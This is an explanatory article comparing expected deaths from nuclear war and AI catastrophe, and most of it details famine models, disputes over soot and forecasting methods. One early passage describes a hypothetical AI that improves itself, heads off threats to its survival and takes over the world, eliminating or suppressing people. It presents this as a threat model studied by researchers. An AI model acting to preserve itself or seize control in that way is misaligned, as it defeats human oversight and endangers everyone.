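# Expected deaths among people alive today: nuclear war compared with AI catastrophe

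## What does it mean to compare the two risks by expected deaths?

Many people who study nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consider them among the few dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. Nuclear weapons have killed people in war only at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. A large nuclear exchange today could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people through blast, heat and radiation. Many more could starve afterwards if soot from burning cities cooled the climate enough to ruin harvests, an effect climate scientists call nuclear winter.

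The danger from AI has no precedent of that kind. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) describes the scenario that worries many researchers, in which people build a system with human-level abilities and it improves itself until its abilities far exceed those of humans. The system then gathers resources and heads off threats to its survival in order to achieve its aims. It would have a reason to take over the world, and to eliminate people or permanently suppress them.

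Anyone with a limited budget for preventing disasters has to weigh nuclear war against AI catastrophe. Those who put AI first often cite the people who would never be born if humanity died out. If we count only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive now, the ranking is less obvious, and expected deaths are a natural way to compare the two risks.

### The sum

To find the expected deaths from a hazard over some period, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by the number of people it would kill, and adds up the products:

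E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₖdₖ

Here p is a probability, d a death toll, and k the number of outcomes on the list. Suppose a hypothetical war has, over the period in question, a 97% chance of not happening, a 2% chance of killing 100 million people and a 1% chance of killing 5 billion. The 2% outcome contributes 2 million expected deaths and the 1% outcome 50 million, so E is 52 million. The most likely result by far is that nobody dies, and none of the outcomes kills 52 million, so E is not a forecast. The conditional death toll is the average number killed if the event happens. In this example it is 52 million divided by the 3% chance of war, or about 1.7 billion.

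A hypothetical asteroid with a 0.5% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has an expected toll of 41 million deaths. This is lower than the war's expected toll, even though the asteroid's worst case is worse. The two tolls would be equal if the asteroid's probability rose to about 0.63%.

Comparing the risks by expected deaths involves choices that a reader may not share. It gives a child's death the same weight as an eighty-year-old's. It also treats a certain loss of 41 million people as exactly as bad as a 0.5% chance of losing everyone, which someone especially averse to the worst case would want to adjust. It measures only the size of each risk, and not how much of that risk a given amount of money could remove.

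### Who is in the count

A neartermist view ranks problems by their effects on people and animals in the coming years or decades. Someone can hold this view for moral reasons, or because they doubt that anything done today will predictably help people in the year 3000, even if they think those people matter as much as anyone. Greaves and MacAskill call a version of this doubt the washing-out hypothesis, and they reject it for extinction because extinction is permanent. In a 2022 forum thread, *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'*, two participants agreed that the word does not pick out a natural category, only whatever is not longtermism.

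On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. A person who never exists cannot be worse off, so on this view the failure to create future people is not itself a loss. The Global Priorities Institute, in its *Summary* of the paper by Greaves and MacAskill, describes the approach as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Extinction is then bad because it kills the people who are alive when it happens. Versions of the view differ over people who are not yet born but will be. Person-affecting and neartermist views often agree in practice, but a neartermist can count a child who will be born in 2040, whom the strictest person-affecting view leaves out. A person-affecting view still allows concern for the far future because, as the Global Priorities Institute points out, there are ways to influence it other than preventing extinction.

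A longtermist view gives great weight to the people who could live in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Their case depends on how many future people there might be. If humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, the lifespan of a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century, the total is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. If digital minds spread across the Milky Way, it is 10⁴⁵. Their main calculations use an expected number of 10²⁴. David Thorstad, cited in Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term*, argues that the Earth's long habitable future does not establish so large an expected number, though Wilkinson finds a reply by Richard Chappell persuasive.

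The table compares extinction with nuclear wars of three sizes. The last column uses the smallest of those totals, 100 trillion future lives, and assumes that humanity recovers from each war without losing any of those lives.

| Deaths in the nuclear war | Share of the present generation | Extinction is worse by a factor of (living people only) | Extinction is worse by a factor of (future lives included) |
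|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2% | 82 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1 billion | 12% | 8.2 | about 100,000 |
| 5 billion | 61% | 1.6 | about 20,000 |

If future lives are counted, the probabilities hardly affect the ranking. Even a nuclear war that was certain to happen and to kill 5 billion people would rank below any danger with more than a one in 20,000 chance of causing extinction. If only people alive today are counted, the same war is 61% as bad as extinction, so it ranks higher if it is more than 1.6 times as probable. A war that kills 100 million would have to be about 80 times as probable as extinction to rank higher. Ratios of this size are well within the range over which forecasters disagree, so the probabilities can determine the ranking.

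The assumption that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war affects the last column a good deal but doesn't affect the one before it. If civilisation never recovered, a longtermist would count the war as nearly as bad as extinction. Someone who counts only deaths among people alive today would get the same number either way.

Many people come close to leaving out future generations when they first judge how bad extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but they did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but allows recovery. This judgement is not very stable, since more people called extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. *Lay beliefs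 about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports American and Chinese surveys in which most people wanted governments to spend much more on preventing extinction but did not rank it above everything else. The median respondent said extinction would have to be about 30% likely before preventing it became the highest priority. A longtermist who accepted even the smallest figure for future lives would set that threshold far lower.

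### Which event the probability refers to

"The chance of nuclear war" can mean anything from one bomb to the end of the species, so forecasters attach a threshold to the question. Five kinds recur:

- any use of a nuclear weapon in war;
- at least 10 million deaths, the line that Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, drew for a nuclear catastrophe;
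- the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, now about 820 million people;
- extinction;
- existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) shows how much the choice matters. In it 169 people, among them 89 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions), forecast nuclear, AI and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the superforecasters' median answers for the years to the end of 2030. They put the chance that a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event at 4%. For the death of more than a tenth of humanity they gave 0.5%, and for extinction, or a population below 5,000, 0.001%. The weapon and the end date are the same throughout, and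 the probability falls by a factor of 4,000. (Only 37 superforecasters answered the question about 1,000 deaths, against 88 for the other two, so the groups do not match exactly.)

Estimates for different levels of harm can seem to conflict when they don't. Williams and colleagues list a 1997 survey in which the median nuclear expert gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. They also list the XPT's nuclear experts, who gave a 3.4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 820 million people, by 2050. The two estimates are compatible because most wars in which someone uses a nuclear weapon might kill far fewer people than that.

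The death toll used in the calculation also has to match the threshold used for the probability. Multiplying the chance of any nuclear detonation by the toll of an all-out war overstates nuclear risk, because it treats every detonation as an all-out war. Using the threshold itself as the toll understates the risk, because the average toll of wars that kill at least 10 million people could be many times higher than 10 million.

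Estimates of existential catastrophe from AI are hard to convert into expected deaths because the term covers more than human extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining it as extinction alone. It also includes collapses from which civilisation never recovers, and some dystopias. In one case that Greaves and MacAskill discuss, an authoritarian government uses superintelligent AI to dominate the world and entrench its ideology permanently. That could ruin the future while leaving most living people alive. A 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI therefore includes outcomes that many people survive, and multiplying it by 8.2 billion gives an upper limit on the expected deaths from such catastrophes. Sources do not always distinguish existential catastrophe from extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, gives the broad definition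 but then treats the two terms as interchangeable because its subject is extinction.

The two risks also partly overlap. A nuclear war that an AI system started would fall into both categories, so anyone adding up the totals has to assign it to one of them or count it twice.

### Annual and cumulative probability

Forecasts also cover different stretches of time. A cumulative probability P is the chance that an event happens at least once in n years, and the annual probability p is the chance in a single year. Getting through n years without the event means getting through each one of them, so if the chance is the same every year, (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − P. Rearranged, this becomes

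p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* applies this conversion to the XPT's forecasts, with n = 78 for the years 2023 to 2100. For a simpler example, Williams and colleagues report a 2005 survey of 79 security experts whose median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Then p = 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 2.2% a year. Dividing 20% by ten gives a similar figure, 2%, but the error from dividing grows with the cumulative probability. A 90% chance over ten years converts to about 21% a year, while dividing gives 9%.

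The formula assumes the same risk every year, and whether that is reasonable depends on the hazard. It fits the forecasts of the XPT's nuclear experts fairly well. They put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying at 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, and all three work out to between 0.11% and 0.12% a year. The risk from a fast-changing technology may be concentrated in a few years. An annual figure is then only an average, and using it to infer the risk over a shorter or longer period can be badly misleading.

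### Why the mean

The sum should use the mean death toll across all possible outcomes. In the invented war example, the most likely toll and the median toll are both zero, yet nobody would call the war harmless. If we assume the war has begun, the median toll is 100 million, because the smaller war is twice as likely as the larger one, while the mean is 1.7 billion. Nearly all the expected deaths come from the larger war, but the median does not reflect how many people that war would kill.

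Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about future people. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while replacing a forecast of 10 billion people per century for one million years with a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100.

A person who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should use the average, 0.55%, for the coming year. It is less clear how to combine many people's estimates. If five forecasters say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, their median is 1% and their mean is 5.3%, so the choice between them changes the expected deaths fivefold. The mean takes account of the high answers, but it also lets one careless answer dominate. Careless answers do occur. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 10 of 161 XPT forecasters who put the risk of nuclear extinction at exactly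 zero, and 7 of 163 who did so for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which describe the middle of a group's opinion well enough. But multiplying a median by a death toll does not give the average of the group's estimates of expected deaths, and the result will usually be below that average when a few members see a much higher risk than the rest.

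## How do famine models arrive at billions of deaths?

Estimates that a nuclear war could kill 5 billion people depend on famine, and on a series of models that estimate how much food would be lost after cities burn. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled six hypothetical wars, from the warheads used to the number of people who could not survive on the remaining food. The smallest war leaves 255 million people without food and the largest 5.3 billion. In all six, most of these people live in countries that no warhead hits.

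In the 1980s, before these models existed, an international scientific committee on environmental problems called SCOPE argued that judging how vulnerable people are to the aftermath of a nuclear war requires estimating how many of them the remaining farms and food distribution could support. Xia and colleagues estimate this for each country.

### From warheads to soot

Each imagined war lasts a week, and its warheads explode over cities and industrial areas. The explosions start firestorms, which send soot high into the air. Sunlight heats the soot and makes it rise further, into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out. Winds then spread it around the world. The effect on the climate therefore depends much more on how much soot rises than on which countries fought.

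Forest fires provide good evidence that soot can rise in this way and stay up. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires produced at most 0.02 teragrams (Tg) of soot (a teragram is a million metric tons). The smallest war scenario has 250 times as much and the largest 7,500 times as much, so the fires are weak evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce. Xia and colleagues took their soot quantities from earlier war scenarios, and *Extinction of the human species* notes that another group of modellers expects much less soot.

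The table lists the six scenarios. A warhead's yield is its explosive energy, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

| Soot (Tg) | Warring countries | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
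| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1,426 million |
| 37 | India and Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2,081 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2,512 million |
| 150 | United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5,341 million |

In the largest war scenario, warheads strike France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and China. The scenarios are examples, and many other wars could produce the same amounts of soot.

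The last column is based on the 2010 population of the countries covered, 6.7 billion. The famine therefore kills about 4% of people in the 5 Tg scenario, 14% in the 16 Tg scenario and 80% in the 150 Tg scenario. If the same shares of today's 8.2 billion people died, about 310 million to 6.5 billion people would die, though this assumes that food production has kept pace with population since 2010. A war with 250 Hiroshima-sized bombs would kill more than a tenth of humanity, the threshold in several of the forecasts, but a war with 100 would not.

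### From soot to harvests

Xia and colleagues put the soot into a climate model that simulates the atmosphere, land, ocean and sea ice. Averaged over the world's cropland, the air cools by up to 1.5 °C in the 5 Tg scenario and by up to 14.8 °C in the 150 Tg scenario. The cooling is greatest one or two years after the war and takes more than a decade to fade. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C cooler than now during the last Ice Age, though that global average includes the oceans, which cool less than farmland. The soot also reduces the sunlight reaching crops, and the cooling weakens the summer monsoons.

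A crop model then estimates how maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat would grow in this weather. Cold slows ripening and damages plants directly. In the 5 Tg scenario, calories from these crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be the largest drop since UN Food and Agriculture Organization records began in 1961. The loss reaches 50% in the 47 Tg scenario. In the 150 Tg scenario it is about 90% at its worst, three to four years after the war. The team assumed that potatoes, vegetables, fruit and other crops, which it did not simulate, would fall by the average of these four.

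Fish cannot replace much of the lost crops. The sea cools less than the land and catches fall less than harvests, but wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat. Xia and colleagues assume that output of meat, milk and eggs also falls, in proportion to the supply of animal feed. Worldwide, about 46% of that feed comes from pasture and 54% from crops and processed products.

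The harvest figures are better supported for the small war than for the larger ones. Six other crop models run on the 5 Tg scenario gave similar or somewhat larger losses. The figures for the larger wars rely on one run of one climate model, fed into one crop model. Most crop models were built for today's climate or a warmer one, so a sudden cooling of more than 10 °C is well outside their intended range.

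### From missing calories to deaths

The death toll comes from the food available in Year 2, the calendar year after the war. The war begins on 15 May of Year 1, so the count ends about nineteen months later. Turning a shortage of food into a number of deaths takes several more assumptions:

- People eat all stored food in Year 1.
- Countries stop exporting food, so each has only what it grows, raises or catches.
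- Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as its food will cover. That is enough for an underweight person to stay alive and do regular work.
- Everyone else gets nothing and dies by the end of Year 2.

If a country has c kilocalories per person per day, and c is below 1,911, the share of its people who starve is

1 − c / 1,911

Under this rule, a hypothetical country of 100 million people with 1,200 kilocalories per person a day can feed 63 million of them, and the other 37 million die. No government would divide food exactly like this. The rule converts a quantity of food into a number of survivors, and the death toll is the number of people the food supply can't support.

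The count ends after Year 2, so it leaves out the worst harvests of the 150 Tg scenario, which come a year or two later. It also leaves out anything survivors might have learned by then about growing food in the cold.

Some of the assumptions matter far more in small wars than in large ones. The next table gives famine deaths, in millions, under four combinations of trade and livestock policy. The second row shows the combination used in the first table.

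| Trade and livestock | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 27 Tg | 37 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade; farmers keep livestock as now | 409 | 1,249 | 1,798 | 2,364 | 2,812 | 5,442 |
| No trade; people eat half the feed grain, animals the other half | 255 | 926 | 1,426 | 2,081 | 2,512 | 5,341 |
| No trade; no livestock after Year 1, people eat half the feed grain | 335 | 1,122 | 1,579 | 2,239 | 2,675 | 5,413 |
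| Trade continues; people eat half the feed grain, animals the other half | 4 | 626 | 1,162 | 1,861 | 2,353 | 5,321 |

Giving half the feed grain to people cuts deaths by 38% in the 5 Tg war but by only 2% in the 150 Tg war, because there is little feed to redirect when almost nothing grows. Killing all the animals leads to more deaths than keeping some, because the other half of the grain and the grass that only animals can eat then go to waste. Households waste around 20% of their food. If they wasted none in the 150 Tg war, deaths would fall by about 5%, from 5,341 million to 5,081 million.

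Trade matters most in the small war. If it continues, famine deaths in the 5 Tg scenario drop from 255 million to 4 million. Most of the 409 million deaths in the first row of that column would occur without any soot. Xia and colleagues calculate that with the normal harvests of 2010, domestic production could have supported only 94.8% of people if trade had stopped. The other 5.2% is about 350 million people, so the soot accounts for roughly 60 million deaths. The estimated toll of a small nuclear war therefore depends mostly on what governments are assumed to do with their exports. In the 150 Tg scenario, trade saves only 20 million people out of 5.3 billion, since few countries have food to export.

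"Trade continues" here means that countries keep trading in the pattern of 2010, not that they share food according to need. Sharing would save many more people in the middle scenarios. With livestock kept as now and the usual household waste, an equal division of the world's food would give everyone enough in the 5 Tg scenario. If people also ate all the feed grain and wasted nothing, everyone would have enough even at 47 Tg, so the 2.5 billion people who die in that scenario could in principle have been fed. It is plausible that they would still starve, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world produced more than enough food. At 150 Tg, however, calories fall by 77% worldwide even after people take half the feed, and no division of what remains would keep everyone alive.

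### Deaths from the explosions

Researchers estimate direct deaths by placing each explosion on a map of where people live and calculating how far its lethal effects reach. Dallas, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Nuclear war between Israel and Iran*, used mapping software to do this for blast and the radiation released in the explosion itself. *Human Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Detonations in New Delhi (India)* divides the injuries in one city into blast-pressure injuries, burns and radiation injuries.

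Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only real attacks on cities against which these estimates can be checked. According to *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, heat, blast and radiation there caused more than 200,000 immediate and short-term deaths, or about 100,000 per bomb. The average in the 5 Tg scenario is 270,000 per bomb, which is plausible for Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on the much larger cities of today's South Asia. The estimates are not precise, though. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an older figure of just over 21 million deaths for a war of this kind, compared with 27 million in the table.

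Direct deaths grow more slowly than arsenals. Raising the yield of 250 warheads from 15 to 100 kilotons, nearly a sevenfold increase, multiplies direct deaths by 2.4, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy and the added area tends to be farther from the crowded centre. Deaths per warhead also fall as the number of warheads rises. In India and Pakistan, 500 warheads of 100 kilotons kill about 330,000 people per warhead, while 4,400 of the same yield kill about 80,000 per warhead in the larger war. The targets differ, but an attacker with thousands of warheads also runs out of densely populated places to hit.

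In every scenario, famine kills 9 to 18 times as many people as the bombs kill directly. A bomb kills people within several kilometres, but soot reduces harvests across whole continents, and the end of trade affects every country that imports food.

The two columns cannot always be added together, because Xia and colleagues do not subtract the people killed in the war before counting those who starve. In the 5 to 37 Tg scenarios, the explosions occur in India and Pakistan, where nobody starves in the model, so the combined toll is the sum of the columns, from 282 million to 2.2 billion. In the 47 Tg scenario, up to 70 million people could be in both columns. In the 150 Tg scenario, nearly everyone in the seven countries under attack would starve anyway, so the explosions hardly change the combined toll. It stays at about 5.3 billion, whereas adding the columns would give 5.7 billion.

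### Where people starve

The following table gives famine deaths in millions for eleven countries, again without trade and with people eating half the feed grain.

| Country | Population in 2010 | 5 Tg | 16 Tg | 47 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,367.4 | 0 | 467.9 | 1,088.0 | 1,361.3 |
| India | 1,205.6 | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 720.5 |
| United States | 312.2 | 0 | 0 | 202.7 | 307.4 |
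| Brazil | 195.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.4 |
| Pakistan | 173.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 140.1 |
| Russia | 143.6 | 0 | 70.8 | 124.9 | 141.9 |
| Japan | 127.4 | 71.5 | 98.2 | 120.0 | 125.2 |
| France | 63.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.2 |
| United Kingdom | 62.3 | 0 | 11.7 | 46.2 | 59.1 |
| Argentina | 40.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | 22.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 5 Tg scenario, most deaths occur in countries that import much of their food. Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Algeria together account for just over half. If trade continues, no one in these four countries starves.

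From 16 Tg upwards, latitude matters more. Crops in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere already grow near their cold limit, and a few degrees of cooling can ruin them. In the 16 Tg scenario, China suffers half of all the famine deaths, though it takes no part in the war, while Pakistan's output of the main crops and sea fish rises by a quarter. The zeros for India and Pakistan don't mean that their people would eat well, because the model covers only the effects of soot. Xia and colleagues expect wrecked infrastructure, contamination and broken supply chains to dominate in the countries that fought.

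Famine deaths also depend on how much food a country normally exports or feeds to animals. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, France, a large exporter, would have more food for its own people if trade stopped. France has no famine deaths in scenarios up to 47 Tg, the level at which the United Kingdom loses almost three-quarters of its population. The United States could use the maize and soybeans it feeds to animals. Giving half of that feed to people leaves Americans with 71% more calories than before the war in the 5 Tg scenario and prevents any starvation up to 27 Tg. In the 150 Tg scenario, famine still kills more than 98% of people in both countries.

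Even then a few countries could feed themselves. Australia could, because wheat would supply almost half its calories once trade stopped, and its wheat does well in cooler weather. Argentina, Uruguay and Paraguay also have enough food if they stop exporting it. If trade continues in its old pattern, Argentina loses 18 million people. New Zealand can feed everyone if it keeps its livestock as now. It loses 1.1 million people if it gives half the feed grain to people and 3 million if it gives up livestock altogether, presumably because so much of its food comes from animals that eat grass. Xia and colleagues think Australia and New Zealand would probably see an influx of refugees, whom the calculation leaves out.

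Some of the results for small countries are doubtful. In the Gambia, output of the main crops and fish rises by 843% in the 150 Tg scenario, so nobody there starves. The gain is probably that large because the model's starting figure for the country's output was very low. Such errors hardly affect the world total, which depends mostly on a few large countries. China and India alone account for 39% of deaths in the 150 Tg scenario.

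### Ultraviolet radiation

Soot in the stratosphere also destroys ozone, which normally absorbs most of the sun's more harmful ultraviolet light. Xu and colleagues estimated how many skin cancer deaths this would cause. They took the change in ultraviolet exposure from earlier climate simulations, multiplied it by a factor for how strongly skin cancer responds to exposure, and applied the result to existing death rates, with adjustments for age and skin colour. They used the population of 2000, did not subtract people killed by the war or the famine, and assumed nobody would change their habits to avoid the sun.

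In simulations of the 5 Tg war, the added ultraviolet light causes between 5,300 and 9,800 additional deaths in the first 10 to 15 years. Over a century the total could reach 75,000, about as many people as skin cancer killed in 2000. Famine in the same scenario kills about 3,400 times that many. Even if trade continued and only 4 million people starved, famine would still kill more than 50 times as many people as the ultraviolet light.

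In the 150 Tg war, skin cancer deaths fall because soot blocks about 90% of the most damaging ultraviolet light within six months. By the eighth or ninth year, the soot has thinned while the ozone is still depleted, and exposure rises to about 40% above normal, but this increase causes fewer deaths than the earlier drop prevents. Xu and colleagues calculate about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths over 15 years and up to 17,000 fewer over a century. The reduction shrinks to about 1,100 when they account for people the famine would already have killed.

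Ultraviolet light could do more harm by damaging crops than by causing skin cancer. Xu and colleagues describe one field experiment in which extra ultraviolet light during early growth cut grain yields by 12 to 20%. The crop model behind the famine figures does not include this effect. The only directly relevant modelling study Xu and colleagues found for nuclear war concerns ocean plankton, so nobody yet knows how many deaths the crop damage would add.

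## How much of the famine toll is in dispute?

The toll of 5.3 billion is based on a scenario in which thousands of warheads explode over cities, the fires lift 150 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere, and survivors find almost no new ways to feed themselves. Researchers disagree about all three assumptions, but most about the soot. Without it there would be no nuclear winter, and a country far from the fighting would lose little more than the food it used to import.

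### How much soot would rise

The argument has centred on one small war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over cities. Scientists from Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research have modelled this war since 2007, and the smallest famine scenario uses their figure of 5 Tg of soot. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) put that much soot into a climate model and found a sudden, long-lasting drop in temperature. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist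 and colleagues, 2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found either result depending on how much fuel burned.

Most of the details of the first two results in the table come from *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020), a comparison by a retired atmospheric scientist. Fuel load is the weight of burnable material per square centimetre of ground.

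| Team | Fuel load (g/cm²) | What happens to the soot | Effect on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers and Colorado | 12.6 to 94.5 in the 50 main target cities | 5 Tg starts at 9 to 13.5 km; 60–70% is in the stratosphere within a couple of weeks | Coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years; effects could last over 20 years |
| Los Alamos | About 1 | Fires produce 3.7 Tg, mostly below 9 km, where rain removes 78% within two months | Small, and limited to the first five years |
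| Livermore, light fuel | 1 (burned) | Weather quickly removes it | No global effect |
| Livermore, heavy fuel | 16 (burned) | Soot reaches the stratosphere | Cooling; soot blocks sunlight for about four years |

The teams hardly disagree about what soot does once it is high in the atmosphere. When Reisner and colleagues started their climate model with 5 Tg in the upper atmosphere, their results were similar to the earlier ones. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compared two climate models of such a war with 150 Tg of soot, and in both the world cooled by more than 8 °C. University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* adds support from a British model, in which a regional war cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in the first year, and Russia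 by about 5 °C. But global models are too coarse to simulate a burning city, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much soot a city would send up.

Soot must rise above the rain, past about 12 km, to last. Over India and Pakistan the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 km, so even the soot in the Rutgers and Colorado simulations starts below it and must be heated by the sun to rise the rest of the way. A few kilometres of starting height can determine whether it gets there. At the latitude of Hamburg the stratosphere begins at about 11 km, so smoke can enter it more easily. Results for South Asia may therefore understate the risk from a war fought further north.

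The surest way to send soot that high is a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column. Engineers worked out rough conditions for one from the fires of the Second World War. At least 1.3 km² must be burning, with half the buildings alight at once, at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre, and only a light wind. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki didn't, probably because of its hilly ground.

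Neither of the two original studies simulated a firestorm. The Rutgers and Colorado group calculated its 5 Tg of soot by multiplying the population density, the fuel per person, the area burned, the share of fuel that burns and the soot it gives off, then subtracting 20% for rain. The group had little data on South Asian cities, so it halved fuel figures from richer countries. It chose the soot's starting height to match the smoke from the Hamburg firestorm and a 2001 Canadian forest fire. The Los Alamos team simulated the fires, but over a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target. The simulated air was dry and stable, and the fire lasted 40 minutes.

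Robock, who also worked on the famine estimates, criticized these choices with two colleagues in 2019. They calculated that the suburb's fuel load was 0.91 g/cm² overall and only 0.14 g/cm² in the central area, too little for a firestorm and less than a tenth of the load in any of the 100 South Asian target areas. They also pointed out that the wartime city fires burned for many hours. Assuming dry air leaves out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which helps smoke rise.

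In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019), the Los Alamos scientists accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, because the blast would knock the buildings down and fires under the rubble would smoulder for lack of air. When they reran the simulation with more fuel, soot roughly doubled at 4 g/cm² but rose only about sixfold at 72 g/cm², because the fire ran short of oxygen. They added that they had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which, judging by vegetation fires, was 10 to 100 times too much. Applying both changes to the original 3.7 Tg gives between 0.2 and 2 Tg. Even the top of that range is less than half the Rutgers and Colorado figure, before accounting for how high the soot rises. Vegetation fires may be a poor guide to what burning cities emit, though,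 and few measurements exist to settle the question.

The reply did not address moisture, which Reisner and colleagues agreed needed more research. Later work suggests this was a serious omission. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a dry plume would have to be at least 60 °C warmer than its surroundings at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere to keep rising into the stratosphere. Their simulated dry plumes fell well short of this. A dry simulation will therefore keep soot low almost regardless of which city burns, so the Los Alamos result is weak evidence that real soot would stay low. But moist air also produces rain, which the Los Alamos team thinks might remove more than the 20% of soot that the other group assumes.

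The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for cooling after American air raids burned 461 km² of 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945, but could not detect any given the uncertainty in the smoke and temperature records. The hypothetical war in South Asia would burn about 1,300 km², nearly three times the area, in a week instead of six months.

On present evidence, the best way to resolve the dispute is to find out how much fuel would burn. If South Asian cities hold as much fuel as the Rutgers and Colorado group estimates, and most of it burns, the Livermore model produces significant cooling, which ZME Science reports as 1 to 1.5 °C. If rubble smothers most of the fires, the light-fuel case is more accurate. Reisner and colleagues called significant cooling from this war "highly unlikely", but a dry simulation of a suburb can't support so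 strong a claim. However, the 5 Tg estimate also depends on firestorms in a hundred cities, and nobody has shown that modern concrete cities burn that way.

There is more room for agreement about a large war. Hess reports Reisner's estimate that a significant effect on the climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities within a region, which an all-out war between the United States and Russia could easily involve. Reisner also said that a 100-kiloton bomb did not produce a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago in his newer simulations. Even if only a tenth of the 150 Tg of soot in the famine model reached the stratosphere, the amount would be close to the model's 16 Tg scenario, in which more than 900 million people go without food.

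### How large a war to plan for

In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review what scientists know about the environmental effects of nuclear war. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025), proposes four scenarios for future modelling: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, one of 400, a regional war of 150, and a single explosion.

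The National Academies committee thought many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. Some involved tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Others assumed that each side would fire its whole arsenal. The committee thought each side would more likely fire about half and keep the rest to defend itself against other countries. Studies in 1975 and 1985 made the same assumption. The committee also wants scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, since strikes on missile silos in open country would burn much less fuel than strikes on cities.

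These are substantial changes to the largest famine scenario, in which 4,400 warheads hit cities. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce 68 Tg of soot and 1,000 would produce 34 Tg. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because an attacker with fewer warheads can still hit the most crowded places. In the scenarios of Xia and colleagues, 500 warheads on Indian and Pakistani cities yield 47 Tg, almost a third as much as 4,400 warheads of the same size yield in the largest scenario. Deaths also decrease less than soot does. With 37 Tg, a quarter of the largest amount, 2.1 billion people still go without food, 39% of the largest toll.

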